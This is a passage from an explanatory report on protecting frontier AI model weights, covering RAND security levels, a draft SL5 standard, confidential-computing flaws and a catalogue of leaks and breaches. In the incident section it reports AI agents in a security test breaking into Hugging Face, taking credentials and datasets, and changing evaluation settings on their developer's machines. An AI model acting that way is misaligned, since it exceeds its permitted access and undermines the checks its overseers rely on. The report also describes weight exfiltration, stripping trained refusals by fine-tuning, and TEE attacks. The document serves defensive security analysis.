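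### Vetting staff and checking suppliers

The outermost barriers control which people and products enter the company. At SL3, every employee has a background check, and people with access to sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. Staff also learn how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting is therefore worth encouraging, but it would probably miss many thieves.

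SL4 requires a programme for people with direct access to the weights, like the one the United States uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. SL4 also includes occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND says such tests may not predict who will betray the company, though some have deterred misconduct.

Vetting works best against people whose past contains warning signs. It works less well against an agent whom a state has prepared for years, or an honest employee who comes under pressure after being hired. To reduce the second risk, SL5 includes bodyguards and support from counterintelligence specialists for people who handle sensitive material.

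Private companies also can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, with verified interviews of the employee and their references at the top, and call this the closest feasible private approximation to government clearance. Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the industry and points out that many technical staff, some perhaps in hard-to-fill positions, are not US citizens.

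Supplier checks guard against tampering that happens before a product arrives. At SL3, any supplier that could reach sensitive material has to be as secure as the AI company. At SL4, only approved programs may run on devices with access. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. A company would then have to secure them at great effort or build its own. Even careful records of how a supplier built its software don't reveal whether the supplier put something malicious in the source code.

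Hardware is harder still to check. Thiergart and colleagues note that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can get around every other security mechanism on it. They recommend physical inspection, including X-rays, and tests on a sample of AI processors before the company accepts a delivery. Sampling should catch a fault that affects the whole batch, but it could easily miss one altered chip among thousands.

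Training data is also part of the supply chain. The draft standard requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and to have people review anything the screening flags. It also states that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

### Guarded buildings

Physical security stops people from taking the machines, attaching devices to them or listening in from nearby. At SL3, at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints separate the machines from any public space. Guards check for intruders about every hour, and searches for planted devices happen about once a month. At SL4, even two people acting together need further approval to enter, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines. SL5 adds armed guards and frequent inspections of the equipment for signs of tampering.

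The draft SL5 standard borrows from the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. These rooms are generally windowless and shielded against radio emissions, with pairs of interlocking doors that prevent one person from following another in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material.

None of this stops a remote attacker or an employee who is allowed inside the building. Guards are also of limited use against a government that sends soldiers or a customer that runs the model in its own building.

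### Isolated networks

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to any outside network, so a remote attacker can't log in to it, and a thief who gets inside has no connection for sending the weights out. RAND makes isolation central to SL5 because it doubts that off-the-shelf products and standard practice can protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

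But some things still have to cross the gap, including new code, training data, replacement parts and the people who work there. RAND cites research on 15 years of state efforts to cross such gaps, so its SL5 measures cover these crossings too. Several people must approve anything that leaves, the storage devices may hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes (GB) may leave in a month by all routes combined.

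Isolation also conflicts with selling access to the model, since customers have to reach it. To solve this, RAND proposes a sealed device that holds the weights and runs the model but physically cannot output the weights. Banks and internet authorities already protect their most valuable encryption keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules. In 2024 RAND knew of no version that could run a large AI model.

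A year later, Thiergart still listed whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5 as an open question. The draft standard avoids the question by covering only development and internal use. Thiergart and colleagues justify this scope by predicting that more of frontier models' value will come from automating research inside the company than from answering customers.

### Limits on outbound data

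If a company can't cut a connection, it can limit how fast data leaves through it. Weights are very large and most legitimate outputs are small, so a hard cap can make theft take years while leaving ordinary work almost unaffected.

The minimum time to copy the weights is T = M / r, where M is the size of the weights and r is the permitted rate. RAND gives the example of a model of 1 terabyte (TB), or 10¹² bytes, on a server that may send out 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour:

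T = 10¹² ÷ (4 × 10⁵) = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

That figure applies if the thief needs every byte. RAND warns that a less precise copy, or only part of a model, might be almost as useful, and advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real one. The minimum time then falls to about 28.5 years, still far longer than any model is likely to stay valuable. In January 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found that compression could shorten copying in its scenarios from months to days.

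A company can also set the cap as a share of the model's size. For SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to limit the total outflow over all connections to about 5 percent of the weights per year. At that rate, stealing all the weights would take at least 20 years at full size, but only two years if their effective size is a tenth of that, which is little protection against a state that can sustain an operation that long. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately will take more research.

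*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* examines several further defences:

- **Forensic watermarks** hide a signature in the weights that records where and when the company made that copy. They took a fraction of a second to add to a layer and survived further training, so the paper rates them the most promising. They help to trace a theft and do not prevent it, and the researchers didn't test them against a thief who deliberately tries to remove them.
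- **Compression-resistant training** makes weights harder to shrink, but only by a modest 3 to 10 percent.
- **Moving-target changes** rearrange the weights at intervals without affecting the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker who knows about this defence can largely undo it.
- **Upload limits** restrict servers to the traffic that customers need. Keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and sound would allow a tighter limit.
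- **Monitoring** should be easier than on an office network, because a server that only answers queries behaves predictably. Large natural swings in its workload could still hide an attack.

RAND describes a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and that companies could adopt them without much inconvenience to legitimate users. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

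Both sides may be right, about different systems. When a few dozen researchers study a large model and need only modest amounts of output, the cap barely restricts them and gives the defender a lot of time. A mass-market product sends out far more. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes a service with 100 million daily users and, in its text-only case, ten pages of text for each of them. At about 30 KB per ten pages, the service would send out 3 TB a day. The SL4 cap for a 1 TB model is 50 GB a year, which this service would reach in 24 minutes. The company could split the traffic among separate installations, each with its own cap, but it would need about 22,000 of them. A looser cap would be practical but would give the defender correspondingly less time.

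Output limits also do little to slow the theft of anything small, such as a research idea that fits in a few lines of code. RAND adds that the limits may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying data out of the building on a storage device.

### Fewer copies, fewer people and joint approval

Every extra copy of the weights is another thing to guard. At SL2, researchers may still make copies on other company servers as long as the copies follow the rules and the security team searches for any that don't. At SL3, the weights stay in a small number of managed places, on machines that aren't used for less sensitive work, and making a new copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which wouldn't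 meet even SL2.

Developers can reduce the number of copies of the weights only so far in production, because a popular model has to run on many machines at once. Having fewer copies also doesn't help if an attacker reaches one of them.

Reducing the number of people with access also lowers the risk, since an attacker could bribe, threaten or impersonate any of them. Suppose each person has a 0.5 percent chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is then about 10 percent with 20 authorised people (1 − 0.995²⁰) and about 39 percent with 100.

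Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless companies sharply cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Many researchers access the weights in their daily work, and measures that hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture were the most controversial of all those proposed for SL4 and SL5. Estimates of the drawbacks and benefits varied widely. Thiergart partly agrees with the sceptics, arguing that the strict compartments typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

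RAND's SL3 benchmark is a compromise that sets a separate limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. This seems more sensible than a single limit on the number of people with access. A compromised researcher who can send out only a small amount of data is much less dangerous than one who can copy the whole file, so a company with good interfaces can reasonably authorise more people.

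From SL3 onwards, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, which stops a lone insider or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. An outsider who controls several employees' computers could still propose a change and approve it overnight, so SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours to give other staff time to notice and object. The draft SL5 standard requires two people for any operation on the weights, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted tier.

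Requiring a second person to review changes can fail if the two people conspire, or if a tired colleague approves a change without reading it. Software often also has an emergency option for skipping review. RAND considers it critical to close such bypasses, because an attacker who finds one no longer needs anyone else's approval.

### Interfaces that allow use but not copying

At SL3, even authorised staff can't open the weight file. They work through one of three kinds of interface.

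The first kind offers a few fixed functions that the security team has judged hard to abuse. For customers, these can be limited to sending text and getting text back. Trusted researchers who fine-tune a model can use functions that pass information forwards and backwards through it without displaying the weights. The second kind lets researchers run any code they like, but the machine limits how much data can leave it, as in the 400 KB example. The third is an isolated room where researchers can do anything with the weights but can't bring electronic devices in or out.

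The first kind is the most convenient and the hardest to get right. A function that is harmless when used once can still leak the model after enough repetitions, so checking that no function copies the file isn't enough. Thiergart and colleagues similarly warn that approved operations can be safe individually but leak data in combination, and say that current commercial AI processors have no mechanism to prevent this. Outsiders may also try to imitate a model by collecting its answers, which any usable interface has to provide. SL3 addresses this with limits on queries per account and monitoring for unusual patterns.

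Restricted interfaces also disrupt ordinary work. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give full access to the weights and don't fit any of the three designs. A company that moves to SL3 would have to rebuild these tools or move the work into isolated rooms.

At SL4, hardware enforces the restriction instead of software. All data passing between the weights and the outside world goes through simple, specialised chips that can't run arbitrary code, so an attacker has far fewer flaws to look for.

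### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. At that point, whoever controls the machine can normally read them. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and shields the TEE even from the machine's operator. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the hardware and the code it is running. The owner of the weights can check the attestation before releasing the decryption key.

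If this works, it stops a dishonest administrator, a cloud provider's employee and an intruder who has taken over the operating system. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was an important next step, though in mid-2024 the technology for AI processors was still immature. RAND includes it in SL4 on the condition that the key never leaves the protected area, only audited and signed code runs there, that code outputs nothing except the model's answers, and the hardware resists physical attack.

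Manufacturers don't promise the last condition. Intel (2025) states that the memory encryption in its server processors gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against that attacker altering data or replaying old data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for one such attack because physical attacks are out of scope.

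The exclusion comes from a design choice. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel's earlier technology for personal computers had stronger guarantees but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. To support up to 1 TB in the server version, the designers gave up some of those guarantees because they expected the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware.

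Chuang and colleagues used physical access to defeat the protections on recent Intel and AMD server processors. They spent less than $1,000 on equipment, mostly on second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They could also forge attestations that appeared to come from a fully updated Intel machine, and could pass NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while running work without protection.

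Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), leaves the exclusion unchanged. Intel has indicated that it cannot repair the encryption in existing processors with an update, so the weakness will last until companies replace the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that a fix needs new hardware and adds that the attacker has to install a device on the machine, which makes closely guarded data centres much safer than other locations.

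The manufacturers' exclusion is therefore reasonable for a data centre with good guards and carefully vetted technicians, but much less so for a model on a customer's premises, where the AI company may want confidential computing because it doesn't trust the operator. Even in a guarded data centre, the guards and the encrypted memory aren't independent layers of defence against a physical attack, because the encrypted memory depends on the guards.

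One remedy is to verify where the hardware is. Intel advises anyone who relies on a platform to find out how well its owner physically protects it. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility. They suggest going further by accepting only individual processors on an approved list.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker can extract a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors, an older generation, with software alone, without physical access. AI processors can inherit such weaknesses from their host machines. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code, and want future AI processors to perform both tasks themselves.

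### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The task force wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its contributors include security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and former government officials. The draft covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. Unlike RAND's levels, the draft is also meant to protect integrity and availability.

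The design has two zones. The outer zone is an isolated network for developing models and using them internally. It can link several sites, with at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each connection so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Inside this network are "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. Researchers and the AI models that work for them run experiments in the outer zone.

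Each enclave has a physical cap on outgoing data, which should prevent theft of the weights even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest making the outputs smaller, for instance by sending out only a model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning. The draft doesn't yet say what the cap should be, so nobody can calculate how long a theft would take.

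The enclaves could also change how companies train models. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and two enclaves can't have a direct network connection. Data too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several data centres might become impossible or require couriers to carry updates between sites every day. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to use instead.

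The draft's other main questions include whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data. Both barriers already look weak. The draft also raises questions about how much a facility's accreditation is worth when the company's own security chief grants it, and whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois would permit the monitoring it proposes. It treats misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat but leaves specific measures against them to later versions.

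The chips may be the hardest part to deliver on time. AI processors that meet the draft's requirements may not be available by the target date, and manufacturers need years to add security features. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge AI companies to press for these features while the chips are still being designed, because the features cannot be added afterwards.

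## What recorded breaches and leaks show

In at least a dozen publicly known incidents between 2022 and November 2026, someone took, used or altered an AI company's internal assets without permission. A complete set of model weights leaked in only two of them, both after the developer had given copies to people outside the company. More often, the culprits got documents, credentials or the use of a model.

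The strength of the evidence varies. A jury has convicted one person, and companies have admitted several incidents. The evidence for the rest comes from a lawsuit, a criminal complaint, one company's account or anonymous sources.

### Leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process and asked websites to remove copies. The files spread anyway, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops.

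The identity of the person who posted the link never became public. There was no sign of a break-in, so it was probably a researcher Meta had approved or someone who got the files from one. Guards and network controls at Meta would not have prevented the leak, because many people outside the company already had full copies. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, so the leak probably did the company little commercial harm.

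In a similar leak in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only as a service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He said the copy was watermarked but did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the employee.

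The leaked Mistral files were also compressed. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model of that size is about 140 GB, while the largest leaked file was roughly 50 GB. Users still found the compressed model good enough to compare with Mistral's commercial product. This supports the advice in RAND's 2024 report that defenders should not assume a thief needs every byte.

Hackers breached Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026 and reached unfinished weights. In the first breach, they used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In the second, they reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider, as Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data,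 billing info during October breaches* (2026).

Fireworks admitted that the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Secrets are the keys and passwords that people and programs use to log in. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's bulletin, describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. These were probably partly trained versions of models the customers were adapting for their own use.

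Published accounts differ on which breach exposed what. Claims Journal connects the incomplete models with the first breach, while Greig lists datasets and "other AI-related data" under the second. The company's word "affected" could mean that the hackers copied the models or only that they could have. Even so, this is the clearest public case of outsiders reaching model weights inside a company's systems. The weights were not those of a leading developer's best model. Fireworks' investigators identified the hackers as a financially motivated group, and they may not have been looking for weights.

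### Employees accused of taking secrets

The best-documented case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's specialised AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. During the same period, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. Ding moved the files to a personal computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

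None of this material was model weights. The government said 105 of the documents were trade secrets, Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. At 3 KB a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 MB. A 1 TB model would be more than 160,000 times larger. With an output limit of 400 KB an hour, which RAND gives as an example, an attacker could send out all the text in 15 hours.

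Google detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Prosecutors wrote in the 2024 indictment that Google searched Ding's past network activity only after learning, in December 2023, that Ding had appeared at an investors' event in Beijing as the head of a start-up. That was about 19 months after the first uploads.

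In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, and the judge found too little evidence of that. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. Chhabria, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the government.

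Ding's theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. The US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

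Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet it went on for almost a year at a company with one of the world's largest security teams. An employee with ordinary permissions evidently did not need much skill to get documents out.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made similar accusations against one of its first engineers, but no court has ruled on whether they are true. In the complaint it filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that the researcher copied trade secrets about its Grok models to personal devices on 25 July, the same day as the second of two share sales worth about $7 million in total. The researcher resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) adds that xAI said it found the copying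 on 11 August in a routine review of security logs, and that the researcher then admitted it in a handwritten note with a lawyer present.

A written confession would be strong evidence, but the public knows of it from the suing company. The facts may also take a long time to emerge. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, the FBI is investigating, so anything the researcher says in the civil case could help prosecutors in a criminal one.

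xAI separately sued OpenAI for allegedly encouraging former xAI staff to bring secrets with them. A federal judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without permission to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes the judge's concern that a contrary ruling could make employers liable whenever they ask candidates about past work. The dismissal concerns OpenAI's conduct and leaves open whether the researcher took anything.

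### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed the engineer on several dates near the room, which the engineer was not authorized to enter. An FBI affidavit alleges that a hidden camera filmed the engineer checking the device.

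The engineer had not entered a plea by mid-October, and the FBI was still investigating. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that this person had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI also said it had used its own AI models to work out where the device came from.

Senior OpenAI staff often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. If the allegation is true, the engineer's job gave access to the building but not to those discussions, and the recorder was a way to hear them. RAND's 2026 study of design know-how had added surveillance from inside a building to its list of attacks months before. A company could still lose research ideas this way even if it protected its weights perfectly.

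### Sabotage at ByteDance

Most of these incidents threatened confidentiality. An exception involved an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed the intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. In November, Chinese media reported that the company had sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging unauthorised code changes.

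Rumours on Chinese social media claimed that the incident affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these numbers seriously exaggerated and said the incident had not affected its commercial services or large language models. A company has good reason to play down such damage, but the sum ByteDance sought in court also suggests that the loss was much smaller than rumoured.

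The public evidence for the sabotage comes almost entirely from ByteDance, so it remains an allegation. If it is true, someone in a junior post could repeatedly disrupt training without stealing anything or breaking in. No one suggested that the intern had planted a backdoor or tried to make a model dangerous.

### Intrusions by outsiders

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two people who knew about it. According to the Times, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

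OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. OpenAI later confirmed that it had dealt with the incident and told its board. No outside authority seems to have checked the executives' judgement about who the hacker was.

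Intruders have also reached OpenAI's data through a supplier. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, which analysed how customers used OpenAI's website for API users. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the hackers got some API users' names, email addresses and locations, but no prompts or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned that criminals could use the stolen details to write convincing phishing messages.

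A more serious incident followed in May 2026. Attackers put malicious code into TanStack, a set of free software components that many companies use, and the code reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from the internal code repositories those two employees could open. The company hired an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the attackers had reached production systems, intellectual property or user data.

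The affected repositories included the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. A criminal could have used these to make a fake version of ChatGPT look genuine. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so. It replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps.

This was the second such attack in about two months. SecurityWeek notes that a March attack on Axios, another software component, had also affected a certificate for OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI then began phasing in stricter settings that would have blocked the malicious TanStack code, but the two devices had not yet received them.

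### Contractors and AI agents

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company initially restricted it to about 40 organisations. On the same day, a few members of a private online chat group began using it without permission. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the story to Bloomberg, which reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed where to find the model, helped by information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services.

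Nobody reported a theft of weights, despite the word "leaked" in that headline. The group could query the model, as any approved user could. Anthropic told Agence France-Presse that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The Next Web reported in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

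Black-box access still mattered here, since Anthropic had restricted the model because of what users could do with it. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but had been using it continuously since launch day and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Criminals also sell access to models. Google's security researchers have described hackers stealing credentials for companies' AI accounts and reselling the access. According to Greig, hackers ran up fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day for some victims, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million. For these criminals, stolen credentials are better than stolen weights because the victim also pays for the computing power.

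OpenAI admitted that its AI agents, rather than a person, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The agents were running in a security test and reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials, according to the notice reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Some agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed evaluation settings there, according to a company statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

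### Comparing the cases

| Incident | Access beforehand | What they got or changed | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Employee | Documents on chips and supercomputing software | Company investigation | Theft proven; appeal pending |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | None known | Discussions of model design | Press report, over a year later | Reported; OpenAI confirmed an incident |
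| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved researcher | Complete weights | Public posting | Leak acknowledged; culprit unknown |
| Mistral, 2024 | Customer's employee | Complete weights, compressed | Public posting | Admitted by Mistral |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern | Disrupted training | Online rumours, then a company statement | Alleged |
| xAI, 2025 | Employee | Confidential information about Grok | Review of security logs | Alleged |
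| Mixpanel, 2025 | None known | OpenAI customers' contact details | Company notice | Admitted |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | One member worked for a contractor | Use of the model | Press report | Reported; Anthropic investigating |
| OpenAI devices, 2026 | None known | Credentials; signing certificates exposed | Company notice | Admitted |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | AI agents in a company test | Datasets and credentials; changed settings | Company notices | Admitted |
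| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Employee, but not cleared for the room | Possibly recorded conversations | Staff found the device | Charged |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | None known | Credentials, datasets, unfinished weights | Company notices | Admitted |

Three of the twelve incidents involved weights, but nobody in those three took a complete model from its developer's own protected systems. Another three involved documents or other technical information, and three involved credentials. This fits how hard each is to steal, since passwords and design documents are small, many people handle them, and they can leave through channels that a company has to keep open.

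In seven of the twelve cases, a person involved already had some legitimate access, assuming an approved researcher leaked LLaMA. Counting OpenAI's agents would make it eight. The access was often modest. Ding was a software engineer, the person accused at ByteDance was an intern, and the leaker of Mistral's model didn't work for Mistral. RAND's 2024 profile describes an insider with little money and great access. The lack of money fits these cases better than the great access does.

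In half the incidents, access came through another organisation. LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked through people to whom the developers had sent copies, and the other four incidents involved a contractor, an analytics firm, a cloud provider and a shared software component. A threat model that covered only the company's own staff and buildings would not have included any of these six.

Only two incidents involved changes to a company's training or testing systems, and no public case shows that anyone planted a backdoor in a vendor's production model. This is only weakly reassuring, because a successful backdoor stays hidden, unlike a file leaked on the internet.

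These proportions are rough because there are only twelve incidents, they differ greatly in seriousness, and another author might count them differently, for example by treating the two Fireworks breaches as separate. Nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many people had the same access and never abused it, so the table can't show how likely an employee or an outsider is to succeed.

### What public records leave out

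An incident becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it. In the LLaMA and Mistral cases, the culprits revealed the leaks themselves by posting the files. A thief who wanted to run the weights privately would have no reason to post them, and the owner might never notice the theft. Publicly known cases of weight theft therefore disproportionately involve people who wanted to share a model, and provide little evidence about people who wanted to exploit one.

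The public record probably overstates the share of incidents caused by insiders. Employees use accounts in their own names, leave traces in company logs and are usually within reach of a court, so companies and prosecutors can name them in public lawsuits or indictments. An intruder abroad may never be identified, and a company that discovers the intrusion may choose to keep it quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023.

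None of the twelve incidents has been proven to be a state operation. The Google case came closest, but the judge found that the government had not proved the connection. States may have rarely tried, tried and failed, or succeeded without anyone finding out. The third possibility is realistic, given the unpublicised state attacks that RAND's experts described.

The absence of public cases is weak evidence that states have not stolen weights. Suppose that states had stolen weights n times and that each theft had an independent probability p of becoming public by now. The probability that none would be public is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 percent, ten thefts would all remain unknown to the public about 60 percent of the time. Under the usual statistical standard, which rejects an assumption that makes the observation less than 5 percent likely, the absence of public cases would rule out 59 or more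 thefts if p is 5 percent, and five or more if p is 50 percent. Nobody knows p, so the absence of public cases is compatible with no thefts or with dozens.

Company statements need similar care. "We found no evidence" can mean that a thorough search of good logs turned up nothing, or that the logs were too poor to show anything. OpenAI's May 2026 statement is relatively informative because it specified what the attackers took and mentioned an outside investigator. Early statements are less reliable. As of 9 October 2026, according to 杨, Fireworks had confirmed access only to internal keys and found no sign that account or model data had leaked. A month later, it told customers about the unfinished weights and warned that it might discover more.

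Secrecy can also make people too confident that a breach has occurred. After the Mythos incident, David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, argued that if a random chat group could reach the model, China must already have done so. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes no evidence for this beyond the group's success. Lindner's claim is plausible if it means only that China could use the model, since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and a state could recruit or impersonate one of them. The argument is much weaker for the weights, because those people could not download them.

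## What each kind of access lets an attacker do

Kinds of internal access differ in whether the vendor can end the harm and in how much else an attacker needs to make use of the access. The chat group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission depended on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could cut the group off. If its members had copied the weights, Anthropic would have had no way to cut them off.

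### Running a stolen copy

A thief who runs the weights on machines the vendor doesn't control escapes the vendor's filters, logs and account bans. RAND considers it "eminently feasible" for such a thief to abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring.

Stolen weights include the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but a thief can remove them with a little more training. Some developers also try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning hides the knowledge rather than removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods. Researchers are looking for safeguards whose removal would be closer in difficulty to retraining the whole model.

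A thief can also privately search the copy for weaknesses. The vendor's product runs the same weights, so a weakness in the copy probably exists in the product too, although the vendor's filters may still block attempts to exploit it.

If a thief offered a stolen model to the public, the vendor could probably recognise it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests adding a harmless backdoor by training the model to react to a secret passphrase, which the vendor could later type into a suspicious service. This doesn't help if the thief never shares the copy.

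### What a thief still needs

RAND lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights: computing power and the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Running the model also takes software and skill. If each processor had 200 GB of memory, a thief would need at least five just to load a 1 TB model, plus software to divide the work between them and someone to keep the system running. Free software does much of this for common architectures, but an unusual one would require capable engineers.

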